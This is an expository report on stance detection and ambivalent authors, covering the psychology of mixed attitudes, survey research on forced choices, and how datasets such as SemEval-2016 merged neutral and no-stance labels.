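# Attributing stance to ambivalent authors: single readings, mixed attitudes and the training of language models

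## What is stance attribution, and what can make a stance hard to name?

Stance attribution is the task of inferring from a text whether its author is for or against a particular target, such as a person, policy or claim. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, usually call it stance detection. Whoever sets the task must state the target in advance. The answer is a label, nearly always from a short list such as favour, against and neither.

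Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) provide a widely used wording of the question in *Detecting Stance in Tweets*, the rules of a public contest for automatic systems at SemEval-2016. They ask whether the author is in favour of the target, against it, or whether "neither inference is likely". In one of their examples, the target is "legalization of abortion" and the person tweeting insists that a foetus has rights too. The tweet contains no statement about the law, yet most readers would infer that its author opposes legalization. The answer is a probable inference about a person, so it can be wrong even when the reader has understood every word.

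Stance differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of a text. Another tweet in the contest rules calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate for 2016. Its sentiment is positive, but if the target is Hillary Clinton, the likely stance is against, because praise for one candidate usually implies opposition to a rival. Mohammad and his co-organisers concede that someone could favour both, and ask only which reading is more probable. Tone and stance can also differ when there is only one target. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone and supportive in stance.

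The same text can have a different stance label when the target changes. *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) discusses a tweet whose author believes in science and wears a mask to protect other people. The label is "favour" when the target is Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the tweet never mentions him. It is "against" when the target is the claim that COVID is a hoax, and "none" when the target is a compact disc.

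### Where people use stance labels

Much of the demand for stance attribution comes from people who want to know what a large population thinks without running a survey. Liu and colleagues suggest that public health bodies could use the stances in social media posts to estimate how well a mask or vaccination rule would work and to notice when the public was tiring of it. Historians can study past opinion in a similar way. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) sorts speeches by whether the speaker showed solidarity with migrants or the reverse. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a language model labels statements made during group deliberation as oppose, neutral or support, and the researchers use the labels to measure opinion in the group.

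US federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, report that agencies are now using large language models to categorise them. The researchers ran four such models on 1,260 comments about a rule on what shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. Their prompt offered only two stances, support and oppose, so it had no label for a commenter who was torn about the rule. Checked against 150 comments that people had labelled, the models averaged between 93% and 96% accuracy on stance. But they differed widely over what the comments were arguing. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 distinct themes and Mistral-Medium 137. High accuracy on stance therefore still left much of the public record open to interpretation.

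The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations by theme instead of stance, and can attach several themes to one response. Even with that option, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that two human reviewers chose identical themes for only 65% of responses. The government plans to roll the tool out fully across departments in 2027, according to its guidance page, *Consult* (2026).

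Assistants attribute stances to the people they talk to. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) concerns dialogue systems that show people views unlike their own. To pick a view, the software first uses what a participant has written to build a profile of their stances on several concepts, such as "hunter" and "outdoor activity" in a debate about hunting. If that profile is wrong, the "alternative" view may be one the participant already holds. A general-purpose assistant makes the same kind of guess without an explicit label. A user who writes at length about a job offer may want to take it, to refuse it, or both.

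### Five situations that look alike

Suppose a city charges drivers to enter its centre, and someone has to label posts about the charge. The posts below are invented. The last column gives each author's probable reply to a direct question, which separates cases that are easy to confuse when labelling.

| Situation | Post | Reply to "Are you for or against the charge?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent author | "The charge gave my daughter air she can breathe, and it's killing my brother's shop. I'm grateful for it and I hate it." | "Both." |
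| Indifferent author | "There's a congestion charge now, apparently. I don't drive and I never go into town." | "I don't mind either way." |
| Unclear text, firm author | "Vote on the charge tonight, seven o'clock, town hall. Please, please turn up." | "Against, obviously." |
| Target with several parts | "Charge the delivery lorries, by all means. Charging nurses on the night shift is indefensible." | "For lorries, yes. For nurses, no." |
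| Clear text, annotators differ | "I'd have raised parking fees instead. But the charge is law now and I'll pay it without complaint." | "I've just told you what I think." |

Psychologists distinguish ambivalence, which means holding substantial positive and negative evaluations of the same target at once, from indifference, which means holding little evaluation in either direction. On a single scale from against to in favour, an ambivalent author and an indifferent one would both end up near the middle, even though the ambivalent author cares far more about the target.

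The person begging the neighbours to turn up has a firm view, not a neutral one, but she left it out of her post. Identifying it would take more information, such as her other posts or her answer to a question. Irony can also make a firm view hard to identify. In *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026), the annotators, who read and label texts, disagreed mainly over irony, sarcasm and rhetorical exaggeration. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (2026) gives a real example, a tweet challenging Florida's governor to open his own offices if he wants all the schools open. The dataset labels the tweet's author as in favour of keeping schools closed. A single language model labelled the tweet as opposing closures, while a system that combined several readings identified the challenge as rhetorical.

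The post about lorries and nurses is hard to label because the question is too coarse. Its wording is clear and its author is not torn. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of someone who accepts that climate change is real and thinks a carbon tax will wreck the economy, when the stated target is "Climate Change Is Real Concern". Such cases are close to ambivalence, since people are often ambivalent because a thing has both good and bad features. Splitting the target is a workable test. The post about lorries and nurses resolves into two firm stances when the question names each group separately. The post about the daughter and the shop doesn't, because the same charge has both effects and its author can't keep one without the other.

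The parking-fees post is hard to label because annotators can agree on what its author thinks and still disagree about which label fits. One may take willing payment as acceptance and choose favour. Another may notice that the author wanted a different policy and choose against, and a third may hold that obeying a law is no stance at all. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between ambiguous input, which lacks the information needed to interpret it, and what they call polyphonic input, on which people can reach different valid judgments. Their example of polyphonic input is a sentence declaring hatred of boomers. Its meaning is clear, but readers differ on whether boomers count as targets of hate speech. Some disagreement comes from sloppy annotation, which is among the sources that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) collects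 from earlier research.

A post can belong to more than one of these situations. In Zhang's climate example, three imagined annotators all read the sentence correctly, but two choose "against" because of the tax and one chooses "favour" because of the science. They disagree because the target has several parts, but the dataset records the minority label as an error.

The rest of this report depends on distinguishing the five situations, which common label sets combine. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), Li, Ning and colleagues gave the models they tested a definition of neutral that covers text with no discernible stance, unrelated text, purely informational text and ambiguous text. The labelling rules in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) assign neutral to a text that criticises or endorses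 both sides. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) repeats a caution from the researchers Küçük and Can that "neither" means the text yields no stance and is not evidence that its author is neutral. The German parliamentary study is an exception because it has a "mixed stance" label for speakers who express both support and opposition, and a separate "none" label for those who express neither.

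### From annotators to a gold label

To make a labelled dataset, researchers collect texts, choose the targets and ask several annotators to label each pair of text and target. Annotators are usually given a forced choice, which means they must pick exactly one option from a list. When they disagree, researchers most often use the majority label, the option that the largest number of annotators chose. The single answer that the dataset treats as correct is called the gold label. Khurana and colleagues point out that reducing several answers to one loses the information about who disagreed.

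For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets on targets such as women driving and electric cars, three annotators independently labelled each tweet as favour, against or none. When they disagreed, a fourth reviewed their answers and assigned the final label, so one person could decide the gold label in those cases. All three annotators agreed on about 63% of the stance labels, and at least two agreed on about 96%. They disagreed mainly over whether a tweet expressed enough of a stance to count as favour or against, and seldom took opposite sides.

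*How Different, or Different How?* also found more disagreement over neutral labels. Its two labellings of the same viewpoints differed on 62% of the entries marked neutral and on 12% of those marked for or against. Even a few careful readers can often disagree. In *Beyond Polarization*, four graduate students labelled 40 statements on a three-point scale, and all four agreed on 37.5% of them. The annotators recorded labels but no reasons, so these figures can't show which of the five situations applied to any given text.

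### What a classifier and a chat model learn

A classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues built theirs from a language model that had already learned general patterns of English. They feed it the target and the text joined together, and it outputs a probability for each label. Suppose it gives 60% to "favour", 30% to "against" and 10% to "none", and the gold label is "against". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of "against", and repeats this process over thousands of examples. The gold label doesn't show whether the annotators all agreed on a tweet or split two to one, so in both cases training pushes the model towards full confidence in a single answer.

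Classifiers also learn shortcuts. Liu and colleagues describe models that did not use the target at all and labelled the mask-wearing tweet "favour" even when the target was a compact disc.

A chat model usually goes through more stages of training, which Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It then trains on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on human rankings of its own outputs, which a separate scoring model turns into a training signal. None of these stages requires a stance dataset, and the user can supply the stance labels in the prompt.

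Li and colleagues tested four general-purpose models this way on VAST, an English dataset of texts and targets, giving them definitions of the three labels but no worked examples. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two cheaper models matched the gold label on 75% to 79% of 3,006 test items. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on VAST's labels reached 79%. These percentages measure agreement with the gold label and don't show whether that label was right about the author.

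### Annotator distributions, soft labels and calibration

If ten annotators label the post about parking fees, six might choose favour, three against and one neither. The annotator distribution is the share of annotators who chose each option, here 60%, 30% and 10%. The majority label is favour, and using it as the gold label discards the other four answers.

Ordinary training would set the target for this post at 1 for favour and 0 for everything else. A soft label keeps the less common readings by setting the target at 0.6 for favour and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two labels, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those values. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues apply soft labels to stance detection because they worry that majority voting pushes minority viewpoints aside.

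Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are correct. Suppose a model labels 100 posts "against", each with a probability of 80%. If the gold label is "against" for about 80 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level. If it is "against" for only 60, the model is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured over many predictions.

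Khurana and colleagues also use the word for a match between a model's output and how common each opinion is among people. By that standard, the ideal output for the parking-fees post is 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that put 100% on favour whenever a six-to-four majority chose it would be perfectly calibrated against majority labels but would badly misreport the split among annotators.

An annotator distribution describes readers' judgements, so a 60% share for favour doesn't mean that the author is 60% in favour. Suppose ten annotators had to choose between favour and against for the post about the daughter and the shop, and again for the plea to turn up at the town hall. They might split five to five on both. The split would reflect the mixed feelings of the parent who wrote the first post, but it would misrepresent the campaigner who wrote the second, who has taken a side.

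## Can someone be for and against the same thing at once?

If asked to choose between for and against, the parent in the congestion-charge example would answer "Both". If that answer can be literally true, then "favour" and "against" each leave out half of what the parent thinks. If it can't, the parent must be on one side or switch between the two, and a reader with enough information could find the right label. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the answer can be literally true, and survey researchers have relevant evidence.

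### Why one scale is not enough

Psychologists have traditionally measured an attitude on a single scale from negative, through neutral, to positive. This puts ambivalent and indifferent people at the same midpoint, a flaw that Kalman Kaplan called the ambivalence-indifference problem in 1972. Word ratings can have the same problem. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* (2023), a study of 24,000 Dutch words, notes that people typically rate mixed concepts such as "bitter-sweet" close to neutral.

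People at the same midpoint can respond differently to the same events. The parent might come to oppose the charge if the brother's shop closed, or to support it if the council compensated him. Neither event would matter much to someone who never goes into town.

To address this, Kaplan split the scale in two. Respondents first rate how positive their reactions are while ignoring anything negative, and then do the reverse. An indifferent person gives two low ratings, while an ambivalent person gives two high ones. Kaplan combined the ratings by subtracting the gap between them from their total, (P + N) − |P − N|, where P is the positive rating and N the negative one. The result is twice the smaller rating, so the larger one has no effect. A person who rates the charge 4 for and 2 against gets the same score as one who rates it 2 and 2, although only the first leans clearly to one side.

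Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin proposed a different index in 1995:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two reactions. The second subtracts the difference between them, so the score falls as one reaction grows stronger than the other. The table applies both formulas to five invented people who rated the charge on scales from 0 to 4.

| Person | P | N | Net position, P − N | Kaplan's index | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin's index |
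|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feelings both ways | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Hardly any feelings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong supporter | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Supporter with reservations | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate feelings both ways | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The later index separates the first two people, whom a single scale would place together. But it is still one number, so it also loses information. The supporter with reservations and the person with hardly any feelings both score 1, though few people would describe them the same way.

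The index also has a statistical problem. If everyone in a sample is more positive than negative, it simplifies to (3N − P)/2, so it mostly measures how negative people are. *Ambivalence versus Valence* criticises ambivalence indices partly for such reasons and recommends analysing the two ratings separately. With 286 American and 126 Chinese participants, this method gave a more revealing and often simpler account of conflicted feelings. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, keep both numbers alongside the index in software for recognising ambivalence in videos, and a stance model could report the same two numbers.

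On this approach, the correct description of an attitude is the pair (P, N). A single label is a fair summary of the strong supporter's attitude, but none of the usual labels (favour, against or neither) fits someone at (4, 4).

### Having mixed evaluations and feeling torn

A person can evaluate something both positively and negatively without feeling conflicted. Psychologists therefore distinguish between objective and subjective ambivalence. They calculate objective ambivalence from P and N, and measure subjective, or felt, ambivalence by asking people how torn they are.

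Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, tested how closely having both positive and negative reactions to something goes with feeling conflicted about it. They asked 323 psychology students about six or seven subjects each, including legalised abortion, their own mothers, White Castle hamburgers and neutral-toned wall paint. On one questionnaire, the students rated their positive and negative reactions separately from 0 to 10. On another, about half an hour before or after, they rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt.

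Across 2,166 sets of ratings, the Thompson index had a correlation of 0.44 with felt ambivalence, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how torn people feel. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin had found a correlation of 0.40 with different subjects and methods. A better formula is unlikely to account for the rest, since the seven that Priester and Petty compared all had correlations between 0.36 and 0.44.

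Their more detailed results show that a person can have a clear overall position and still feel torn. When students rated their weaker side at 0 or 1, those with a stronger main reaction felt less conflicted. When they rated it above 1, the strength of the main reaction made no detectable difference. A supporter of the congestion charge with many reasons in favour and a few real objections might therefore feel as torn as someone whose reasons were evenly balanced.

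Several things could explain why the two measures differ. A person's good and bad reactions may not come to mind together, so they don't feel torn at that moment. People can also feel torn because someone important to them disagrees with them, even if their own reactions are all positive or all negative. And since conflict is unpleasant, some people may not want to admit they feel it.

An annotator who reads "I'm so torn about this" has good evidence that the author feels ambivalent, but can't tell from it what the author's evaluations are. A calm list of three benefits and three drawbacks is evidence of mixed evaluations, though its author may feel no conflict. Asking the author would help, but people report their feelings less reliably when those feelings are mixed. *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions* (2025) studied 311 people and found that those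 with more mixed feelings were less certain of what they felt. Strong positive or negative feelings on their own were associated with greater certainty.

### Do good and bad feelings occur together?

Psychologists broadly accept that an attitude can contain both positive and negative evaluations, but they disagree about whether someone can feel good and bad at the same moment.

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that people can be for and against the same thing at once. In their evaluative space model, one system responds to what is attractive and a partly separate one responds to threats. Usually one becomes more active as the other becomes less active, but both can be active together. Cacioppo and Berntson expected such states to be unpleasant and often brief, because feelings exist to guide action and mixed feelings prompt opposing actions.

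James Russell holds that pleasant and unpleasant feeling are opposite ends of one dimension, so that any degree of one excludes the other. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, explain why researchers can't test this simply by correlating people's ratings of how happy and how sad they are. If the two feelings are true opposites, the expected correlation is −1 with one kind of response scale but only −0.467 with another. The weaker figure arises when each scale starts at zero, because everyone who is at all sad then scores zero for happiness, whether they are slightly sad or miserable, and the relationship is no longer a straight line. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that the feelings coexist. To show that, researchers need to find individuals who report both.

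Even those reports can mislead. Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale that ran from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to name the points in between. All gave the lowest unnamed point a negative word such as "sad", although the researchers had meant the bottom of the scale to indicate only an absence of happiness. Someone who marks a low number may therefore mean "sad", and someone who marks the middle may mean "neither". Carroll and Russell then used a stricter method, first asking whether people felt happy at all and then asking only those who said yes to rate how happy. They asked about sadness in the same way, and only 11% reported both.

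Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, used this stricter method where mixed feelings seemed most likely. About 44% of people who had just watched *Life Is Beautiful*, a tragicomic film about a father and son in a Nazi concentration camp, reported feeling both happy and sad. So did about 54% of students moving out of their dormitories and 50% of students on their graduation day. Few students did on an ordinary day.

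Russell pointed out that about half the participants reported only one feeling, even in situations the researchers had chosen to evoke mixed emotions. Some of the others may have been describing the film, which has happy and sad parts, instead of their own state. Or they may have switched quickly between the two feelings and reported them as simultaneous. Daniel Kahneman had suggested this in 1992, comparing it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see from one angle and then another, but never both at once.

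Larsen and McGraw tried to rule out rapid switching in experiments published in 2011. Viewers held down one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad, and the researchers counted only the periods when both buttons were down for more than a second. These took up more of a bittersweet clip than of a comparison clip that was happy and then sad. Russell replied that the bittersweet clip gave viewers many occasions to switch and the comparison clip perhaps only one, so overlapping button presses would be more common even if the feelings alternated. Mixed feelings were also rare, and in two of the experiments most people never reported them during a clip of nearly 20 minutes.

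Some brain imaging evidence suggests that people with mixed feelings aren't just switching rapidly between two emotions. Researchers at the University of Southern California scanned people while they watched a poignant animated film, and Neuroscience News reported that the brain activity associated with mixed emotion held steady over time. But a single distinctive feeling, such as poignancy, could also produce a steady pattern.

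The dispute matters less for stance than it may seem, because Russell accepts that people can evaluate one thing in opposite ways at once, such as judging that a biscuit tastes good but is bad for their health. Larsen and colleagues also note that Russell's side allows for mixed evaluations and denies only mixed happiness and sadness. So the parent can judge the charge to be good for the daughter and bad for the shop on either theory. But if feelings alternate, the date of a post matters, because "I hate this charge" could accurately describe how the parent felt on Tuesday night but be a poor guide to what the parent would say on Wednesday.

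### What happens when a survey asks for one answer

Many people give different answers when researchers ask them the same political question twice. Two well-known explanations have different implications for stance labels. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion and answer almost at random, in which case their correct label is "none". Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people have stable opinions and that vague questions measure them badly. If so, there is a correct label, and better questions would help to find it.

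In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people are internally conflicted about most political issues. A person has many considerations, some on each side, and answers from whichever ones come to mind when the interviewer asks. To test this, they used interviews in which people said what came to mind when they heard a question, such as whether the government should guarantee jobs. People regularly raised points on both sides. On this account, an answer is like a sample from the person's considerations, so it can change with the day or the preceding question.

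A 1948 experiment fits this account. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question had brought fairness to mind. It seems more likely that a third of the sample cared about both security and fairness than that they had no opinion about Communists or misunderstood the wording.

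If Zaller and Feldman are right, the most accurate description of a person's stance would be how often they would take each side. Unlike an annotator distribution, this would describe the author, not the readers. Survey respondents also sometimes answer insincerely to cheer for their party or annoy the researcher, and people who post online do the same.

The answers a survey offers also affect what people say. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments on this for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, they asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. When the interviewer offered only those two answers, about 22% of people volunteered that the law should stay as it was. When the interviewer offered that answer too, about 40% chose it. In both versions, though, about 60% of the people who took a side wanted divorce to be more difficult.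 Across their experiments, offering a middle answer typically raised its share by 10 to 20 percentage points.

A forced choice can therefore show reasonably well which side is ahead in a population while misdescribing many of the individuals in it. But adding the middle answer brings back the difficulty that Kaplan described, because "Stay as it is" suits someone who likes the present law, someone who is torn and someone who doesn't care.

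Another option is to let people say that they have no opinion. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found reasons to doubt this approach in nine experiments across three household surveys. The people most likely to choose "no opinion" were those with the least education and those who put little effort into answering, and they chose it more often late in an interview. Removing the option did not make answers less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that many people who say they have no opinion do have one and are avoiding the work of reporting it. By contrast, Krosnick, Colm O'Muircheartaigh and Armen Helic found that adding a midpoint to a rating scale made the ratings more reliable.

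These results are the best evidence in favour of making people choose. *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli* (2026) describes the same advantage in laboratory studies, where a choice between positive and negative reveals a leaning that people might otherwise hide by answering "neutral". It also points out that a person who chooses "positive" may have seen more good than others did, or less bad, and the answer can't show which. Krosnick's findings don't solve this problem, because they concern people who claim to have no opinion. The parent has two opinions, so "no opinion" would be the least accurate answer.

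### In-between belief

Some philosophers think the problem lies in belief itself, not just in the list of answers. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is sometimes not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. One of his examples is a man whose belief in God comes and goes with his mood and surroundings. Another is the slow forgetting of a name, where there may be no moment when the belief disappears.

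Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Most believers match most of the pattern. A person who matches half of it is in between, and once someone has described which half, there is no further fact about whether the person "really" believes. Schwitzgebel distinguishes this from being 50% confident, because someone who is 50% confident would hesitate everywhere, whereas the man in the example may be sincerely sure in church and equally sure of the opposite in a bar. Schwitzgebel later extended the approach from beliefs to attitudes in general.

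A full description of the parent would therefore cover what they say at home, what they say in the shop and how they vote. If these conflict, no single label is correct. "Neither" would also be wrong if it meant that the parent had no stance, since they have strong tendencies both for and against.

The opposing view is that a belief is a definite state inside a person, which their behaviour may not reliably reveal. For Jerry Fodor, believing something means having a mental representation of it, a kind of inner sentence that is either present or absent and that plays the right role in thought. Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) explains how behaviour can mislead. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble although they fully believe it will hold them. Gendler attributes the trembling to a separate, more automatic state, which she calls an alief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric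 Mandelbaum raise a general objection to accounts like Schwitzgebel's. They argue that people act as they do because of what they believe, so a belief must be more than the pattern of behaviour it is supposed to explain.

If this view is correct, there is always a fact about what an author believes, and when interpreters disagree, at least one of them is missing something. But that fact may not fit a single label. A person can store "the charge is good" and "the charge is bad" in different compartments of the mind and use each in different settings, in which case "both" would be a definite and correct answer.

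Each view is more convincing for some people than for others. The campaigner who begged the neighbours to turn up at the town hall had a definite stance that the post didn't show. With the parent, it is hard to say what a hidden stance would be. Reading more posts by the same person can help an annotator tell the two cases apart. Ten more by the campaigner should reduce the uncertainty, because they will all express the same stance, while ten more by the parent would probably add evidence for both sides.

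Patricia Greenspan's *A Case of Mixed Feelings* (1980) offers an explanation of how ambivalence can be reasonable. Suppose two friends compete for the same prize and one wins. The loser may be both glad and unhappy that the friend won. Both feelings are about the same event, so splitting the target doesn't remove the conflict here, although it did for the post about lorries and nurses. Only the reasons differ. The loser is glad because the friend is happy, but unhappy because of the lost prize.

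Greenspan argues that someone who loses to a friend can reasonably feel both happy and unhappy about the friend's win, but can't reasonably judge it both good and bad all things considered. An overall judgement has to take every reason into account, whereas an emotion can be appropriate in response to some of the reasons and remain appropriate when a new reason on the other side appears. The loser has no duty to average the two feelings into mild indifference, and doing so would make them a worse friend and a less serious competitor.

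On this account, a person can be ambivalent and still have a net stance. The parent may decide that clean air matters more, vote to keep the charge, and go on hating what it does to the shop. "Favour" would then be the correct label for the parent's overall judgement but an incomplete description of their attitude. Another parent with the same feelings might never reach an overall judgement, and for that person "favour" would be wrong.

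## How did stance datasets come to leave out mixed attitudes?

A parent who votes to keep the congestion charge but hates what it does to the shop has a net stance, which a record of the vote would show. Early stance research used settings like this, where people had to take a side or had already chosen one, so two labels were usually enough. Researchers later applied much the same labels to tweets, whose authors may never have had to choose.

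### Votes and debates

Thomas, Pang and Lee (2006), in *Get out the vote*, tried to tell from speeches in the US House of Representatives whether the speaker supported a bill. They collected 3,857 speech segments from 53 debates held in 2005 and labelled each with the speaker's vote, "yea" or "nay". Using votes spared them from annotating the speeches by hand, but it also gave a member with serious doubts the same label as an enthusiast who voted the same way.

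Thomas and colleagues knew that a vote does not always reflect a speaker's opinion. In a footnote, they distinguish whether a speech supports a bill from what the speaker really thinks. The two may differ because of a backroom deal or a change of mind. They also removed every speech containing the word "amendment", since a member can like an amendment and dislike the bill. That made the labels more accurate, but it removed some speeches in which members were likely to approve of one part of a proposal and reject another.

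Online debates had a similar structure. Somasundaran and Wiebe (2009), in *Recognizing Stances in Online Debates*, called their task "debate-side classification". When someone argues in a two-sided debate, it is reasonable to ask which side they are on. A tweet comes with no vote and often no debate, so annotators have to infer the side, if there is one.

### What SemEval-2016 did with a mixed tweet

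The stance contest at SemEval-2016 extended the task to tweets. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first shared task of its kind. Mawqif-XT, a dataset from 2026, still uses similar labels and the same scoring method. The organisers made most of their decisions for good practical reasons, but several of those decisions made it harder to label an attitude as mixed.

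*A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets* describes how the organisers collected tweets on six targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They searched for hashtags that favoured a target (#Hillary4President), opposed it (#HillNo) or took no side (#Hillary2016), and sampled equally from each group to get enough examples of both sides. As a result, for most targets, about two thirds of the sample came from people who had ended a tweet with a partisan hashtag. People who are torn seem less likely to do that, so the sample probably had a smaller share of mixed tweets than ordinary discussion does.

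The organisers then deleted those hashtags, because leaving them in would have made the task too easy. If an ambivalent author had a net stance, the hashtag might have been the only sign of it.

Annotators chose the most likely of four statements: the tweeter supports the target, opposes it or is neutral towards it, or the tweet gives no clue. The instructions for "neutral" required some evidence of neutrality in the tweet, and explicitly allowed the label when the tweeter partly supported and partly opposed the target. The organisers' example was a tweet whose author saw strengths and weaknesses in Clinton and "could vote either way".

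The scheme did have a category for ambivalent authors, which also covered indifferent ones. But the instructions gave five reasons for choosing "supports" and five for choosing "against", including praising an ally of the target and repeating someone else's view. An annotator who thought a mixed tweet leaned slightly one way could reasonably have picked that side as the most likely answer.

**Merging two options.** Annotators hardly ever chose "neutral". The dataset paper gives its share as less than 0.1% of the data, and the task paper as less than 1% of instances. Both can be true, since each is an upper limit, but neither paper explains the difference. In a dataset of 4,870 tweets, the size of the one the organisers released, these limits would mean fewer than five tweets and fewer than 49, respectively.

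The organisers expected many tweets to reveal no stance and few to reveal a neutral one. With so few neutral examples, a separate class would have been almost useless for training or testing a classifier, so they merged "neutral" and "no clue" into a single label, "neither". But that label covered both a tweeter who had given reasons for and against Clinton and one who had said nothing about her.

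At least eight people annotated each tweet, and the organisers kept it only if at least 60% of them chose the same label. About a quarter of the tweets failed this test according to the dataset paper, and 28% according to a companion paper by Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*. The organisers noted that some tweets were too vague or ungrammatical to label and that some annotators had done poor work. They called the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set the rejected tweets aside for future study. On average, 73.1% of annotators agreed with the majority label across all the tweets, and 81.85% did so across the tweets that were kept.

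The table shows what would happen to three invented tweets by ambivalent authors, assuming that the organisers merged the two options before they applied the threshold. The task paper reports the steps in that order.

| Choices of eight annotators | Largest share after merging | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supports, 3 against | 62.5% favour | Enters the dataset as "favour" |
| 4 supports, 3 against, 1 neutral | 50% favour | Set aside |
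| 1 supports, 1 against, 4 neutral, 2 no clue | 75% neither | Enters the dataset as "neither" |

In the last case, half the annotators chose the option that allowed for a mixed attitude, but the gold label doesn't reflect their choice. Removing disputed tweets can also affect how confident a classifier becomes, which is a separate statistical problem.

**Scoring the systems.** The official score was

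F = (F_favour + F_against) / 2

Each term is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. For "favour", precision is the share of tweets labelled "favour" by the system that also have that gold label. Recall is the share of tweets with the gold label "favour" that the system found. "Neither" has no term, so a system gets no direct credit for using that label correctly, but it loses precision if it labels a "neither" tweet "favour" or "against".

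The organisers borrowed this approach from information retrieval, where most documents are irrelevant to any given search. Few tweets taken at random reveal a stance on a chosen target, so a system that labelled every tweet "neither" could achieve high accuracy while being useless. This argument works well for a random stream of tweets but less well for the contest's main test set, where only 18.4% of tweets were labelled "neither".

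One of the organisers' baselines shows how little the score depended on that label. It gave every tweet about a target the more common side for that target, so it got every "neither" tweet wrong. It still scored 65.2, better than 14 of the 19 teams, while the winning team scored 67.8. Mohammad and colleagues explain that the baseline did well mainly because most targets had more opponents than supporters while climate change had the reverse, which balanced the two F1 scores.

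The organisers also had the stance tweets annotated for tone a few months later. This time the questionnaire had an explicit option for language that was partly positive and partly negative. The organisers merged it with the option for tweets that used neither positive nor negative language, and the combined class made up about 7% of the data.

The tiny "neutral" class is weak evidence that few of the tweeters were ambivalent. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, an ambivalent person may well express only one side in a single tweet, which was then limited to 140 characters. The annotators judged each tweet separately, so they could find a mixed attitude only if both sides appeared in the same tweet.

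### Datasets that kept a mixed option

Sentiment researchers have offered annotators a mixed option more often than stance researchers have. Their results help show whether mixed texts are too rare, or too hard to agree on, to justify a label.

Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 4*, collected opinions about particular aspects of laptops and restaurants. They used the label "conflict" when a reviewer expressed both positive and negative sentiment about the same aspect, as in a remark that some sushi was not the best in New York but was always fresh. They considered choosing the dominant sentiment instead, but thought annotators would struggle to agree on which it was.

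"Conflict" was uncommon, and it was rarer when the dataset divided the restaurant or laptop more finely. It applied to about 2% of the specific terms that reviewers mentioned, such as "waiter", but to about 5% of broader categories, such as service. One reviewer liked the waiter but regretted that the waiter had no supportive staff to work with. "Waiter" got a positive label and "staff" a negative one, so service as a whole got the label "conflict". As with the lorries and the nurses, the mixed attitude disappears when each part gets its own label.

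The organisers took this further in the next year's contest, *SemEval-2015 Task 12* (Pontiki, Galanis and colleagues, 2015), by asking about one attribute of one thing at a time, such as the quality of the food or the size of the portions. They found that opposing opinions about the same attribute were now "very rare" within a sentence, and dropped the "conflict" label. When one did occur, they chose the dominant sentiment, the option they had thought too difficult a year earlier. For example, they applied the label "positive" for usability when a reviewer wrote that an operating system "takes some getting used to" but was well worth it.

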